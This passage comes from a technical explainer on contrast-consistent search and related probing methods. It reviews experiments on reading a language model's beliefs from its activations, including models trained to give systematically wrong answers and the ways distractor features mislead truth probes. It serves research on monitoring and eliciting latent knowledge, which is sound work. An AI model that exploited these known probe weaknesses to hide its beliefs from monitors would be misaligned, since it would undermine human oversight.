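CCS starts with questions that have two possible answers. For each question, the researchers write a contrast pair, which is two texts that are identical except for the answer at the end. One text might ask whether the review "I loved this movie" is positive or negative and end with "positive", while the other ends with "negative". Exactly one answer is correct, but training doesn't use labels showing which one. The researchers run the model on both texts and record the activation at the last token of each, x⁺ and x⁻.

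These activations differ in two obvious ways, the final word and the truth of the text. A probe that recognised only the word "positive" would give opposite, confident answers for every pair without using the review. To prevent this, the method subtracts the average x⁺ from each x⁺ and the average x⁻ from each x⁻, which removes whatever the texts ending in "positive" have in common.

The probe then turns each activation into a number between 0 and 1,

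p(x) = σ(θ·x + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

The vector θ gives the direction, b is a constant, and σ is the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts θ and b to minimise the sum of two losses, averaged over all pairs:

consistency loss = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]²

confidence loss = min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}².

The consistency loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The confidence loss is zero when at least one of the two probabilities is 0.

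Suppose that θ·x + b is 2.2 for the text ending in "positive" and −1.4 for the one ending in "negative". The sigmoid turns these into probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2. The consistency loss is (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01, the confidence loss is 0.2² = 0.04, and the total is 0.05. Other outputs for the same pair would have these losses:

| p(x⁺) | p(x⁻) | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
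| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

A useless probe can minimise either loss alone. One that always outputs 0.5 has zero consistency loss, and one that always outputs 0 has zero confidence loss.

To answer a question, the method averages the probability that "positive" is right and the probability that "negative" is wrong. In the example this gives ½(0.9 + 0.8) = 0.85, which is above 0.5, so the probe puts the question in the "positive" group.

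The last two rows of the table have the same loss although their answers are opposite, so training cannot determine whether high values mean true or false. Burns and colleagues tried both readings on each test set and reported the higher accuracy, so no reported result can fall below 50%. They also describe a way to settle the sign without labels. If statements A and B fall into different groups, one of them must be false, so the statement "A and B" is false and whichever group it falls into is the false group. A later review posted beneath Burns's post objects that the sign is fitted on the test set for CCS but not for competing methods. According to the reviewer, who relied on other people's experiments, a fairer comparison lowers the headline numbers significantly but leaves the findings mostly intact.

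The researchers also used labels to balance each dataset so that both answers were right equally often. If "positive" were right 90% of the time, most of the x⁺ would be true, so their average would contain much of the truth signal, and subtracting the average would remove it. The variance that truth contributes to the pair differences is proportional to q(1 − q), where q is the share of questions with the answer "positive". At 90%, this variance is 36% of its value at an even split. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* (2023) reports that such imbalance can stop CCS from working.

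### Accuracy on ten datasets

Burns and colleagues tested six language models on ten datasets covering the sentiment of reviews, the topics of news articles, whether one sentence implies another, story endings, reading comprehension and common sense. They took 1,000 examples from each dataset (500 from one small dataset), trained on 60% of them and tested on the rest, with about nine phrasings of each question. They compared CCS with zero-shot answers, which are the answers the model gives the higher probability when asked directly. They also calibrated this baseline by shifting the threshold so that each answer comes up half the time. As a ceiling, they trained a supervised probe on the same contrast pairs with labels.

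The averages leave out one model, T0, because its training had included nine of the ten datasets. Guessing would give 50%.

| Model | Calibrated zero-shot | CCS | Supervised probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3% | 62.1% | 79.8% |
| DeBERTa | 76.3% | 78.5% | 86.1% |
| GPT-J | 56.0% | 61.7% | 78.1% |
| T5 | 58.8% | 71.5% | 84.6% |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4% | 82.1% | 89.8% |
| Average | 67.2% | 71.2% | 83.7% |

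It's surprising that a direction found without labels does this well, but the four-point lead over zero-shot answers is weaker than it looks because most of it comes from T5. Across the other four models, CCS leads by less than two points. CCS also falls 12.5 points short of the supervised probe, and that gap is widest for RoBERTa and GPT-J. GPT-J is the only one of the five models with the decoder-only design of most chatbots, in which the same layers process the input and generate the output. Its activations clearly contain more information about the right answers than CCS finds. Burns acknowledges in his post that the method sometimes does no better than chance and may be less consistent in models of GPT-J's type. Fabien Roger, who tested CCS further in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* (2023), thought people had often been too excited about the results.

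### Transfer and misleading prompts

A probe might do well by picking up something specific to one dataset, such as which label is usually correct, so Burns and colleagues trained CCS on each dataset and tested it on all the others. Training on Amazon product reviews gave an average accuracy of 71.8%, slightly better than training on each test dataset. The direction also transferred between datasets with different answer words, for example from "yes" and "no" to "positive" and "negative". If the directions for sentiment and reading comprehension were at right angles, one could not transfer to the other, so the directions must at least overlap.

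Two features of the test make transfer easier. The researchers subtracted the averages separately for each dataset, so the probe's threshold did not have to transfer. They also picked the better sign for each test set, so a probe that got nearly everything backwards on a new dataset would count as a success. Two kinds of question with opposite truth directions would therefore have appeared to share the same one.

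They also tried to make the models answer wrongly by putting a series of absurd answers before each question, such as that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. Most models coped well, but UnifiedQA's zero-shot accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS accuracy on the same model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. The activations therefore appear to keep the right answer when the output is wrong, although a prefix of correct answers had a similar effect, so the prefix may reduce accuracy just because it is unlike the text the model normally receives. The result also depends on which part of the model CCS reads. The 83.8% comes from the encoder, which processes the input. In the decoder, which produces the output, CCS accuracy fell from 81.0% to 73.5%.

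A cleaner test used a version of DeBERTa trained only to fill in missing words. The researchers put the answer word near the start of the text and read the activation at the end, where the model's output should contain little information about the answer. CCS still classified 93.7% of Amazon reviews correctly, against 71.6% for a classifier built from the model's output at the same position. Evidently, CCS can find information that the output there doesn't show well. The researchers acknowledge that none of these experiments involved a deliberately deceptive model.

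### Few pairs and the top principal component

Burns and colleagues offer two pieces of evidence that truth is concentrated. A few pairs can be enough to find the direction CCS uses, and that direction is often the one along which pairs differ most. The accuracy of CCS doesn't show that truth is concentrated, since any linear probe uses a single direction.

For the first, they trained CCS on 1, 2, 4 or more unlabelled pairs, drew 32 random samples for each number, and tested on all phrasings of the questions. More pairs improved accuracy, but even a single pair sometimes worked well, and results differed greatly between datasets. The training pairs came from whichever phrasing gave the best zero-shot accuracy, so this test also relied slightly on labels.

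Success with one pair indicates how large the truth signal is relative to everything else that differs within a pair, but not how many dimensions the signal occupies. In the 4,096-neuron example from the first section, truth is exactly one-dimensional and the right direction classifies 99.9% of statements correctly. If we instead use the difference between the two activations in one pair as the direction, it classifies only about 61% of new pairs correctly. The true signal in that difference has a length of 6, while the noise has a length of about 90 because it adds up over thousands of neurons. Needing many pairs is therefore compatible with a one-dimensional signal, and the datasets where one pair was enough must have either a much stronger signal or noise confined to fewer directions.

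For the second piece of evidence, Burns and colleagues dropped the two losses. They took the difference x⁺ − x⁻ for each pair, after subtracting the averages, and divided the differences into two groups, a method they call contrastive representation clustering (CRC). The simplest version finds the top principal component of the differences and splits them at zero along it. Its average accuracy was 70.1%, compared with 71.2% for CCS. A second version, which reached 70.2%, looks for a direction along which the differences form two tight groups, by minimising the variance within the groups as a fraction of the total.

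The top component thus gets about 95% of the way from guessing to CCS, and it does so without any notion of truth or negation in its objective. Scott Emmons concludes in *Contrast Pairs Drive the Empirical Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* that the pairs do nearly all the work. He also explains why the two methods agree, using a derivation he credits to Nora Belrose, the first author of *LEACE*. Let X be the score of x⁺ along some direction and Y the score of x⁻. After the subtraction both have an average of zero, so

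Var(X − Y) = E[X²] + E[Y²] − 2E[XY].

The first two terms are large when scores are far from zero, which corresponds to confidence. The third is large when the two scores in a pair have opposite signs, which corresponds to consistency. The top principal component maximises the sum of all three terms, so it optimises roughly the same properties as CCS.

Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, tested the two losses separately on Llama-2-7b. On five datasets where CCS did well, training with the confidence loss alone still gave 81–100% accuracy, while the consistency loss alone gave 60–70%. This is because confident probabilities require scores far from zero, so the confidence loss favours directions of high variance. The consistency loss can be satisfied by a direction along which the activations hardly vary, since all the probabilities are then near 0.5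 and each pair adds up to about 1, whatever the direction represents. Variance therefore seems to explain more of CCS's success than logical consistency, which was the method's original motivation.

### Why pairing makes truth stand out

In the version of the 4,096-neuron example with 50 other sources of variation, such as topic and sentence length, truth was only the 51st principal component. Now suppose the activations come from pairs of texts with the same topic and nearly the same length. When we subtract one activation from the other, these other sources of variation cancel, while the truth signal, which is +3 in one text and −3 in the other, doubles to +6 or −6. The differences have a variance of 38 along the truth direction (36 from truth and 2 from noise) and 2 along every other direction. Truth is now the first principal component of the differences, although the model's activations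 haven't changed.

The ranking therefore reflects the experimental design as well as the model. It is still informative about the model, because the members of a pair could have differed in many other ways, and the differences related to truth would not come first if the model represented truth weakly. But even in this example, the top component accounts for less than 0.5% of the variance of the differences, so more than 99.5% lies in other components.

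Pairing also fails to remove variation that the two texts don't share. Suppose one of the 50 sources is the sentiment of the proposed answer, and it varies independently between the two texts. Its variance of 25 then doubles to 50 in the differences, and sentiment replaces truth as the largest source of variance.

Schouten and Bloem found this pattern in COPA, a dataset where the model chooses the more plausible cause or effect of an event. They ranked directions by how much the pair differences vary along them compared with the activations. The top direction for COPA separated pleasant events from unpleasant ones. The second predicted the right answer 70% of the time, better than the best of 30 runs of CCS (68%). For Amazon reviews, one direction stood out, as Burns and colleagues would expect. For SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, the scores declined gradually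 down the ranking. CCS was least reliable on the datasets where no direction stood out, and its accuracy there depended heavily on its random starting point.

The choice of token also matters. When Schouten and Bloem read activations at the full stop after the answer instead of at the answer itself, the top component's accuracy fell to between 51% and 56% on three datasets, including Amazon, while CCS stayed above 90%. They suspect that the component matched a direction with high overall variance. That direction could be one of the rogue dimensions from the previous section, which respond strongly to full stops.

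A monitor that reads a model's ordinary output has only one activation for each token, with no opposite to subtract, so variation that would cancel in a pair can interfere. Suppose one of the other sources in the example, with a standard deviation of 5, lies at 60 degrees to the truth direction instead of at right angles. It doesn't affect the pair differences, but it adds a standard deviation of 2.5 to the scores of single activations, and the accuracy of the truth direction on them drops from 99.9% to about 87%. A supervised probe could tilt its direction to avoid the interference, but CCS gets no training signal to do so if the interference never appears in its training pairs. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) also cautions against comparing CCS directly with supervised probes on unpaired prompts, because they receive different activations. The number of dimensions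 truth occupies in unpaired activations is therefore a separate question, and the main evidence on it comes from supervised truth directions.

The datasets may also make truth easier to find. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, argue that common test sets often contain no feature more prominent than truth. They built some datasets that do contain such features and others with unbalanced labels, and no method they tried worked reliably on either kind. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, tested a later method that also uses no labels on a more extreme case. They defined the better of two poems as the one that mentions the sun. The method did no better than guessing, as one should expect, since nothing in the model connects the sun with the quality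 of a poem.

### Burns's few-features hypothesis

Even a prominent truth direction might represent what people believe rather than what the model has inferred. In his post, Burns suggests that this is manageable because a model will consistently represent only a few "truth-like" features. It would often be useful for a model to represent whether a statement is true and whether a human would think so. Burns doesn't expect a permanent feature for whether Bill Gates in particular would think so, because that is rarely useful.

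Burns's plan is to list the candidate directions and then pick out the right one. The first step is to find a direction with something like CCS, then search for another that also has a low loss but whose answers are uncorrelated with those of the first, and repeat. Each further bit of information halves the list. Burns imagines needing one to three bits, enough to choose among two to eight candidates, and says that even ten bits (1,024 candidates) would probably not be very different. Some of those bits might come from the model itself. On questions too hard for any human, the "what a human would say" feature should be near 50%, whereas the model's own belief should be confident.

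Burns presents this as a rough sketch and says the CCS results don't show that one can separate a model's beliefs from what a human would say. Schouten and Bloem's rankings partly test the listing step, with mixed results. Amazon reviews gave a short list. On COPA the first entry was sentiment, which isn't truth-like, and on SNLI the list had no obvious place to end.

The number of bits also depends on how many dimensions truth has. In the cities and arithmetic example from the first section, truth has one direction, a, for cities and another, b, for arithmetic. CCS gives a + b and a − b the same loss because both assign opposite, confident scores to the two texts in each pair, but a − b gets every arithmetic question backwards. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar et al., 2023) proves more generally that a probe tracking any yes/no property of the questions can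 reach zero loss. If there were eleven topics, each with its own truth direction at right angles to the rest, 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations would have the same loss, ignoring the overall sign. Choosing among them would take ten bits, not counting any needed to distinguish truth from human beliefs. If the eleven topics shared one direction, we would only need to determine its sign.

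## What later tests of contrast-consistent search found

Burns's plan for identifying a model's beliefs works only if few directions have a low CCS loss. Fabien Roger tested this in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* by rerunning CCS on GPT-J and UnifiedQA, a model trained specifically to answer questions. He kept only the datasets on which a supervised probe reached at least 90% accuracy and repeated every experiment with ten random seeds.

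Part of the original result held up. A single CCS probe trained on all the datasets was about as accurate as separate probes trained on each one, so CCS isn't just finding a different quirk in each dataset.

### Probes with random weights

Roger also tried untrained probes with random weights, which averaged 75% accuracy on some of the easy datasets. CCS allows a probe's sign to be flipped, so scores can't fall below 50%, but on a test set of several hundred questions this raises the average score from random guessing by only a point or two.

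A random probe can do this well only if truth is a very large part of what differs within a pair. Let s be the length of the truth signal in the pair differences and n the typical length of the noise. If the noise is normally distributed and spread over many directions, random probes have an average accuracy of

1/2 + arctan(s/n)/π.

In the 4,096-neuron example, s is 6 and n is about 90, which gives an average of 52%. An average of 75% requires s to equal n, in which case truth accounts for about half the variance in the pair differences. A method that favours high variance would almost certainly find a signal that large.

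In a comment beneath the post, Burns took the random probes' performance as slight further evidence that accurate directions can be prominent. He doubted that random probes would do so well on most models and datasets, and he pointed out that going from 75% to 95% accuracy removes four fifths of the errors. Roger's advice to compare CCS with random probes instead of with 50% accuracy still seems right, and Burns agreed.

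### Twenty probes at right angles

Roger used recursive CCS, an idea he credits to Nora Belrose, to see how many good directions there are. He trained twenty CCS probes in sequence, requiring each one's direction to be at right angles to all the earlier ones. Average accuracy declined only slightly from the first probe to the last, especially on UnifiedQA, where removing the first direction lowered it from 92% to 91%. Roger concluded that CCS finds one of many truth-like directions. Combinations of these probes also tend to work, so he estimated that identifying the right one would take at least 20 bits of information, whereas Burns had hoped for one to three.

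Roger then deleted the difference of means between true and false statements. The accuracy of both CCS and supervised probes dropped to about 50%.

It looks as if truth occupies at least twenty directions by one experiment and exactly one by the other, but neither conclusion follows. The theorem in *LEACE* guarantees the drop to chance, however many dimensions carry the information. (Roger notes that in some datasets a few outliers shift the means enough for a classifier to stay above 50% accuracy, but that evidently didn't happen here.)

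The twenty probes don't show that truth occupies twenty dimensions either. A linear probe is useful only if its average score differs between true and false statements, so its direction must have some component along the difference of means. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* cites a proof by Belrose that this component is positive for every linear probe that separates the classes. Many perpendicular directions can have such a component, as long as the squares of their cosines with the difference of means add up to at most 1. Twenty perpendicular probes could therefore each have a cosine of 0.22.

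In the example where the class centres lie three units either side of the midpoint along v, suppose that each new probe has a cosine of 0.4 with what remains of the difference of means. The first probe has 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 units of signal. Deleting its direction shortens the remaining signal to 3 × √(1 − 0.4²) = 2.75 units, so the second probe has 1.1 units, and so on. Accuracy then depends on how the noise is distributed, so the table compares noise of one unit in every direction with noise of two units along v and 0.1 in every other direction.

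| Probe | Equal noise in all directions | Noise mostly along v |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 88% | 93% |
| 2nd | 86% | 93% |
| 10th | 71% | 93% |
| 20th | 59% | 90% |
| v itself | 99.9% | 93% |

In both columns, truth is one-dimensional and deleting v would reduce every linear probe to chance accuracy, but only the second column resembles Roger's results.

A larger gap between the classes can't explain the slow decline if the noise is equal in every direction. Twenty orthogonal probes that are each 91% accurate would then need class centres about six noise units from the midpoint, and the best single direction would make about one error in a billion. Real supervised probes are far less accurate. Burns and colleagues' averaged 89.8% on UnifiedQA. So the noise must be uneven, with much of it along the same direction as the signal. This is plausible, because an ambiguous review should lie near the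 midpoint whichever probe one uses. One of Roger's readers described an extreme case in which every neuron holds the same value plus a tiny error of its own, so any single neuron is nearly as good as the average of them all.

### Whether the probes agree with each other

Burns's main reply to Roger was roughly that he cared about how many *functionally* different truth-like features a model has, and that twenty orthogonal probes may sort examples into true and false in nearly the same way. If two clusters are far apart in a high-dimensional space, many planes can separate them.

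Roger's accuracies can't settle this, because two probes that are each 91% accurate may make the same errors or different ones. One could count how often the probes agree. In the equal-noise example, the first two probes make independent errors and agree on 78% of statements. With the noise mostly along v, they agree on 98%. One could also combine the scores of all twenty probes. The best weighting would reach 99.8% accuracy with equal noise but no more than 93% with uneven noise. A reader suggested an experiment of this kind, and Roger replied that he didn't expect it to help much, since a linear combination should do at most slightly better than a supervised linear probe.

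Burns also proposed improving the CCS direction by computing the difference between the means of the two groups into which CCS sorts the statements. In the equal-noise example, with plenty of data, this raises the cosine with the true difference of means from 0.4 to 0.99, because wrongly sorted statements shorten the estimated difference but barely change its direction. I expect it to help less when the sorting errors are systematic.

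Burns's plan would still have a problem if two probes agreed on ordinary reviews, because they might disagree when a statement is false but a character in the text believes it. A convincing test of functional equivalence would have to include such cases.

### What a low loss shows

Roger also checked whether CCS probes have a low loss on questions they weren't trained on. A probe that always outputs p has a loss of (2p − 1)² + p², which has a minimum of 0.2 at p = 0.4. CCS probes sometimes had a loss above 0.2 on test data. They often gave both answers in a pair a high probability, or both a low one.

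A probe can have a high loss of this kind and still be highly accurate. If it assigns 0.9 to both answers, that pair has a loss of 1.45, so one such pair in seven raises the average above 0.2 even if the rest are perfect. The final answer depends only on which of the two probabilities is larger, and the probes usually gave the right answer the more extreme score. Roger concluded that the directions aren't very truth-like and that CCS works by finding a region of activation space that contains relevant information. Burns replied that accuracy matters more than loss, and that a method without labels can always be trained on data that includes the questions of interest.

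I think Roger's finding is the more worrying of the two, because on GPT-J a probe with 4,096 weights can reach a low training loss on 600 pairs with almost any assignment of answers. Roger recommends more data or stronger regularisation, which penalises large weights.

On GPT-J the results also depended on the last words of the text. When Roger added "That's right!" or a request for a mark after the answer, CCS on the last layer became much less accurate. Supervised probes did as well as before, so the last layer evidently still contained the truth signal that CCS had trouble finding. CCS did better eight layers earlier.

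### Arbitrary properties and inserted opinions

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, by researchers mostly at Google DeepMind, disputes the link between the CCS loss and truth. Its first proof shows that a probe can reach zero loss by tracking any yes/no property of a question. Let h be 1 if the question has the property and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the probe outputs h for the text with the first answer and 1 − h for the text with the second, so that its final answer to each question is h. The two outputs always add up to 1, so the consistency loss is zero, and one of them is always 0, so the confidence loss is zero too.

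A second proof covers probes with imperfect scores. Take any probe, and wherever its answer differs from h, replace each of its two outputs p with 1 − p. The probe now answers h for every question, and its loss hasn't changed, provided the confidence loss treats outputs near 1 the same as outputs near 0. (The original loss rewards only outputs near 0, so the researchers used a symmetrical version.)

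The proofs don't show that a linear probe can represent every such property on new questions, or that training would find it. Farquhar and colleagues therefore inserted properties into the text to see what the probes would learn. Their main tests used Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model, and film reviews from IMDb. They trained CCS from 50 random starting points, along with two simpler methods that also use no labels: the top principal component of the pair differences, and k-means, which sorts the differences into two clusters.

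In the simplest test, a random half of the reviews had the word "Banana" added after the answer, and the rest had "Shed". All the methods that didn't use labels fell to 50% accuracy at classifying the reviews' sentiment. Many of the CCS probes instead distinguished "Banana" from "Shed" with 100% accuracy, and the simpler methods usually did too.

They then replaced the random words with a sentence saying that Alice, supposedly an expert, thinks the review is positive or negative, with her opinion chosen at random. The probes mostly predicted Alice's opinion and did poorly at predicting the sentiment of the review itself. The effect was weaker in FLAN-T5, a model trained to follow instructions, and became clear only when the researchers repeated Alice's opinion in several ways. They acknowledge that the probe may not represent Alice's beliefs, since it could be detecting only whether the word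 in her opinion matches the word in the answer.

In a subtler version, the text never stated Alice's view of the example being tested. The task was to name the topic of a passage, and earlier examples showed Alice deliberately giving wrong answers whenever the topic was a company, because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half the CCS probes reproduced her wrong answers about companies while remaining accurate on other topics. The simpler methods mostly gave the correct answers.

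These results fit the idea that the methods find whatever varies most within pairs. On one dataset, the top principal component still corresponded to the correct answer after the researchers added "Banana" and "Shed", and the second corresponded to the random words. The simpler methods still found the correct answer there. The experiments are artificial, but a real dataset could contain prominent properties that nobody has noticed. Prompt wording can also affect accuracy when no distraction is added. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, an instruction to interpret each question literally improved the probes' accuracy on Chinchilla.

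The proofs also strengthen the objection to Burns's few-features hypothesis. Farquhar and colleagues think it useful for a model that predicts internet text to represent the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people. A person with consistent beliefs rejects the negation of whatever they accept, so the representation of any such person's beliefs would satisfy the CCS loss. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), by Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann, reached a similar conclusion. According to Farquhar and colleagues' summary, it found that CCS sometimes learns features uncorrelated with truth and argued that consistency alone can't guarantee that a probe tracks truth.

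Farquhar and colleagues also support Scott Emmons's view that contrast pairs account for most of CCS's accuracy. On Chinchilla, the simpler methods were generally as accurate as CCS and varied less between runs. CCS and the top principal component gave the same answers more often than two independent methods of equal accuracy would. This agreement is weaker evidence than the accuracy results, because any two reasonable methods will tend to fail on the same difficult questions.

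### The dispute over "Banana" and "Shed"

Readers questioned whether the first experiment could have worked as described, because both texts in a pair end with the same random word. A probe that detects "Banana" would output 1 for both, which would give the maximum consistency loss.

Rohin Shah, one of the researchers, answered that the probe had learned a combination of the random word and the answer word. The combination is an exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two conditions holds. Here the conditions can be "the text ends with Banana" and "the answer is negative".

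| Answer word | Random word | Probe output |
|---|---|---|
| positive | Banana | 1 |
| negative | Banana | 0 |
| positive | Shed | 0 |
| negative | Shed | 1 |

The two texts in each pair now have opposite outputs, so the loss is zero. The probe's final answer is "positive" for every "Banana" question and "negative" for every "Shed" question, whatever the review says. Subtracting the average activation of all the texts that end in "positive" doesn't prevent this, because half of those texts have an output of 1 and half have 0.

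A linear probe can compute the XOR of two conditions only if the model has an extra direction for it. If the model had only one direction for each condition, the four combinations would lie at the corners of a rectangle, and no straight line can separate one pair of opposite corners from the other. It seemed unlikely that a model would have a direction for something so useless. Marks (2024), in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, set out to prove Shah wrong but came to agree with him.

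Marks used statements about the locations of cities, half of them negated, and put "Alice:" or "Bob:" in front of each. In the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2, linear probes could tell almost perfectly whether a statement contained exactly one of "Alice" and "not". They still could after he subtracted each group's average activation from the negated and ordinary statements separately, which is the step that matters for CCS. Chance seems an unlikely explanation, since Marks rejected it after repeating the experiment on a copy of the model with shuffled weights.

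The effect varies in strength. In a similar test on another model, one reader got over 90% accuracy for each of the two conditions but at most 75% for their combination. A linear classifier can get three of the four possible cases right using only the directions for the two conditions, so 75% doesn't require an extra direction. In Marks's data, the separate conditions appeared among the top three principal components, while the combination appeared only from about the sixth onwards.

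Truth in a contrast pair is also a combination of this kind, because whether "the sentiment is positive" is true depends on whether the answer word matches the review's sentiment. Truth and the random word therefore enter the CCS loss in the same way, and every property of the question that the model combines with the answer word adds another candidate to Burns's list.

### Attempts to repair CCS

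Shah's explanation suggests subtracting a separate average from each of the "Banana" and "Shed" groups of texts. This would remove the unwanted combination, because within the "Banana" group it depends only on the answer word. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, do this without knowing the distracting words in advance. They average the two activations in each pair, which largely cancels whatever differs between the answers, including truth. They then group similar averages with a clustering algorithm and subtract the means separately within each group. The table gives their results for the language model Mistral-7B. The first two columns are for film reviews and the others are for CommonClaim, a dataset of true and false claims.

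| Method | Random words | Alice's opinion | Plain question | "Interpret literally" | "Professor Smith" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCS | 53% | 56% | 66% | 73% | 76% |
| CCS with Cluster-Norm | 77% | 77% | 65% | 74% | 76% |
| Top component | 51% | 68% | 66% | 79% | 79% |
| Top component with Cluster-Norm | 81% | 69% | 66% | 79% | 79% |
| Supervised probe | 94% | 85% | 81% | 81% | 81% |

When the text contains random words, CCS is less accurate than a supervised probe, and Cluster-Norm closes more than half of that gap. It does not reduce CCS's sensitivity to the wording of the question. Laurito and colleagues attribute that sensitivity to a change in the kind of knowledge the model represents, such as an imagined professor's knowledge. But the supervised probe is 81% accurate with all three wordings, so the information is equally easy to read each time. A simpler explanation may be that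 the wording only changes how prominent the information is.

In their replication, Alice's opinion also misled the probes less than Farquhar and colleagues had reported, and the experiment with the anti-capitalist Alice did not produce the effect in any of the three models they tried.

EleutherAI, the research group where Belrose works, took a different approach in spring 2023. Its method, VINC-S, looks for a direction w that maximises a weighted sum of four quantities:

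wᵀ(αA₁ + βA₂ + γA₃ + σA₄)w.

A₁ rewards high variance across statements, A₂ rewards similar scores for paraphrases of the same statement, and A₃ rewards opposite scores for a statement and its negation. Where labels are available, A₄ rewards a large gap between the average scores of true and false statements. The best w is the leading eigenvector of the matrix in brackets, so a computer can find it directly and the result doesn't depend on a random starting point.

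The team tested VINC-S on models with deliberate flaws, described below, and judged the project largely unsuccessful. With a standard question format, and averaged over all layers, the best versions had an AUROC of 0.648, compared with 0.630 for the plain difference of means and 0.611 for the top component of the pair differences. Variance mattered, although the team had suspected it wouldn't. Paraphrases helped slightly at most, and the reward for negation made results worse. That is further evidence against the original rationale for CCS, although the differences between methods were small.

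### Models trained to give wrong answers

Most of these experiments tested whether CCS finds the right answer when the model's output is also fairly accurate. The more important case is a model whose output is wrong although its activations contain the right answer. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues created such "quirky" models by further training eight language models on 12 sets of questions. The models learned to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the question and to make a systematic error when "Bob" appeared. In addition problems with "Bob", for instance, they learned to accept a sum whose first digit was one too high.

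The right answers could still be read from the model's activations on Bob's questions. A probe trained on those questions with correct labels had an AUROC of 0.862, compared with 0.867 for the equivalent probe on Alice's questions. In a harder test, the researchers trained probes on Alice's easy questions and applied them to Bob's hard ones. They scored each probe by how much of the gap it recovered between two reference points. A score of 0 matches a probe that has learned Bob's errors (average AUROC 0.53), and a score of 1 matches a probe trained on correct answers to Alice's hard questions (0.87).

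| Probe | Trained on Alice's easy questions | Trained on all questions |
|---|---|---|
| CCS | 0.54 | 0.15 |
| Top component of pair differences | 0.54 | 0.36 |
| Difference of means | 0.69 | – |
| Supervised probe on single texts | 0.68 | – |
| Supervised probe on contrast pairs | 0.75 | – |

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) recovered about half the gap, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.71. So it often finds the right answer when the model's output is wrong, but less often than supervised methods do. The fairest comparison is with the supervised probe on contrast pairs.

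The results in the second column are worse for CCS. Training on every question nearly eliminated the benefit, although CCS does without labels precisely so that it can be trained this way. The "Banana" experiment suggests a reason. When the training data mix Alice and Bob, the name varies from question to question, and a combination of the name and the answer word can have a low loss. CCS also did much worse when the wording varied. With a mixture of question formats, its score on Mistral-7B dropped from 0.67 to −0.01, while the supervised probe's score on pairs dropped only from 0.87 to 0.83.

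CCS had one advantage over supervised probes. In the later layers, supervised probes trained on Alice's questions sometimes followed the model's wrong output on Bob's questions, while CCS and the top component rarely did. Their accuracy on familiar questions also predicted their accuracy on Bob's well. Mallen and colleagues suggest looking for a supervised method with the same tendency.

### The state of CCS in 2026

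On the evidence so far, a supervised probe trained on contrast pairs is a better choice than CCS for anyone who has reliable labels for some easy questions. The pairs have held up better than the rest of the method, and Schouten and Bloem's 2025 ranking of directions still relies on them.

Tests by Canavan and colleagues in 2026 confirmed that the problem of prominent distractions remains unsolved. Supervised probes aren't a proven alternative for questions that people can't answer, because they have to generalise from questions that people can answer.

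## How many dimensions factual truth takes up

The experiments on CCS don't settle how many dimensions truth occupies in the activations of single statements. Researchers have mostly used labelled data to find out. The first detailed study found what looked like a single direction, and later studies have reported between one and eight dimensions. Much of the disagreement comes from counting dimensions in different ways.

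### A single direction from labelled statements

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) studied three sizes of the language model LLaMA-2 using short statements that are plainly true or false, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four". To find where the model stores a statement's truth, they used one prompt with the true statement that Toronto is in Canada and another with the false statement that Chicago is in Canada. They copied single activations from the true prompt into the false one and recorded how far the model's answer moved towards "TRUE". Apart from activations at the city's name and the position where the answer appears, the ones that made a difference were at the statement's last word and the punctuation mark after it, so Marks and Tegmark read truth from the activations at the punctuation mark.

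In the two larger models, true and false statements from the same dataset separated clearly along the top two principal components. Each dataset uses one template and one topic, so little besides truth varies, which makes the separation easier.

Marks and Tegmark computed a truth direction by subtracting the mean activation for false statements from the mean activation for true ones. They then tested whether the model uses this direction. They gave the model two Spanish translations labelled "TRUE" or "FALSE" and had it label a third. They added the direction to the activations for false statements and subtracted it from those for true ones. A score of 0 means that this had no effect, and a score of 1 that the model labelled false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it normally labels true ones, or labelled true statements "FALSE" as confidently as it normally labels false ones. The table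 gives the results for the 13-billion-parameter model, with directions from datasets that contain no Spanish translations.

| Data used to find the direction | Method | False to true | True to false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Cities | Difference of means | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Cities and their negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Cities and their negations | CCS | 0.31 | 0.73 |
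| Cities and their negations | Difference of means | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Difference of means | 0.70 | 0.54 |

Pushing activations along one direction can evidently change the model's answer a great deal. The comparison between methods is less informative because the pushes differed in size. Marks and Tegmark scaled each push to move the probe's score from the average for false statements to the average for true ones. For the difference of means, δ, the push is δ. For a probe whose direction lies at an angle φ to δ, the push has length |δ|cos φ, and its component along δ is only |δ|cos²φ. At 60 degrees this component is a quarter of |δ|, so logistic regression could change the answer less even if the model responded only to movement along δ.

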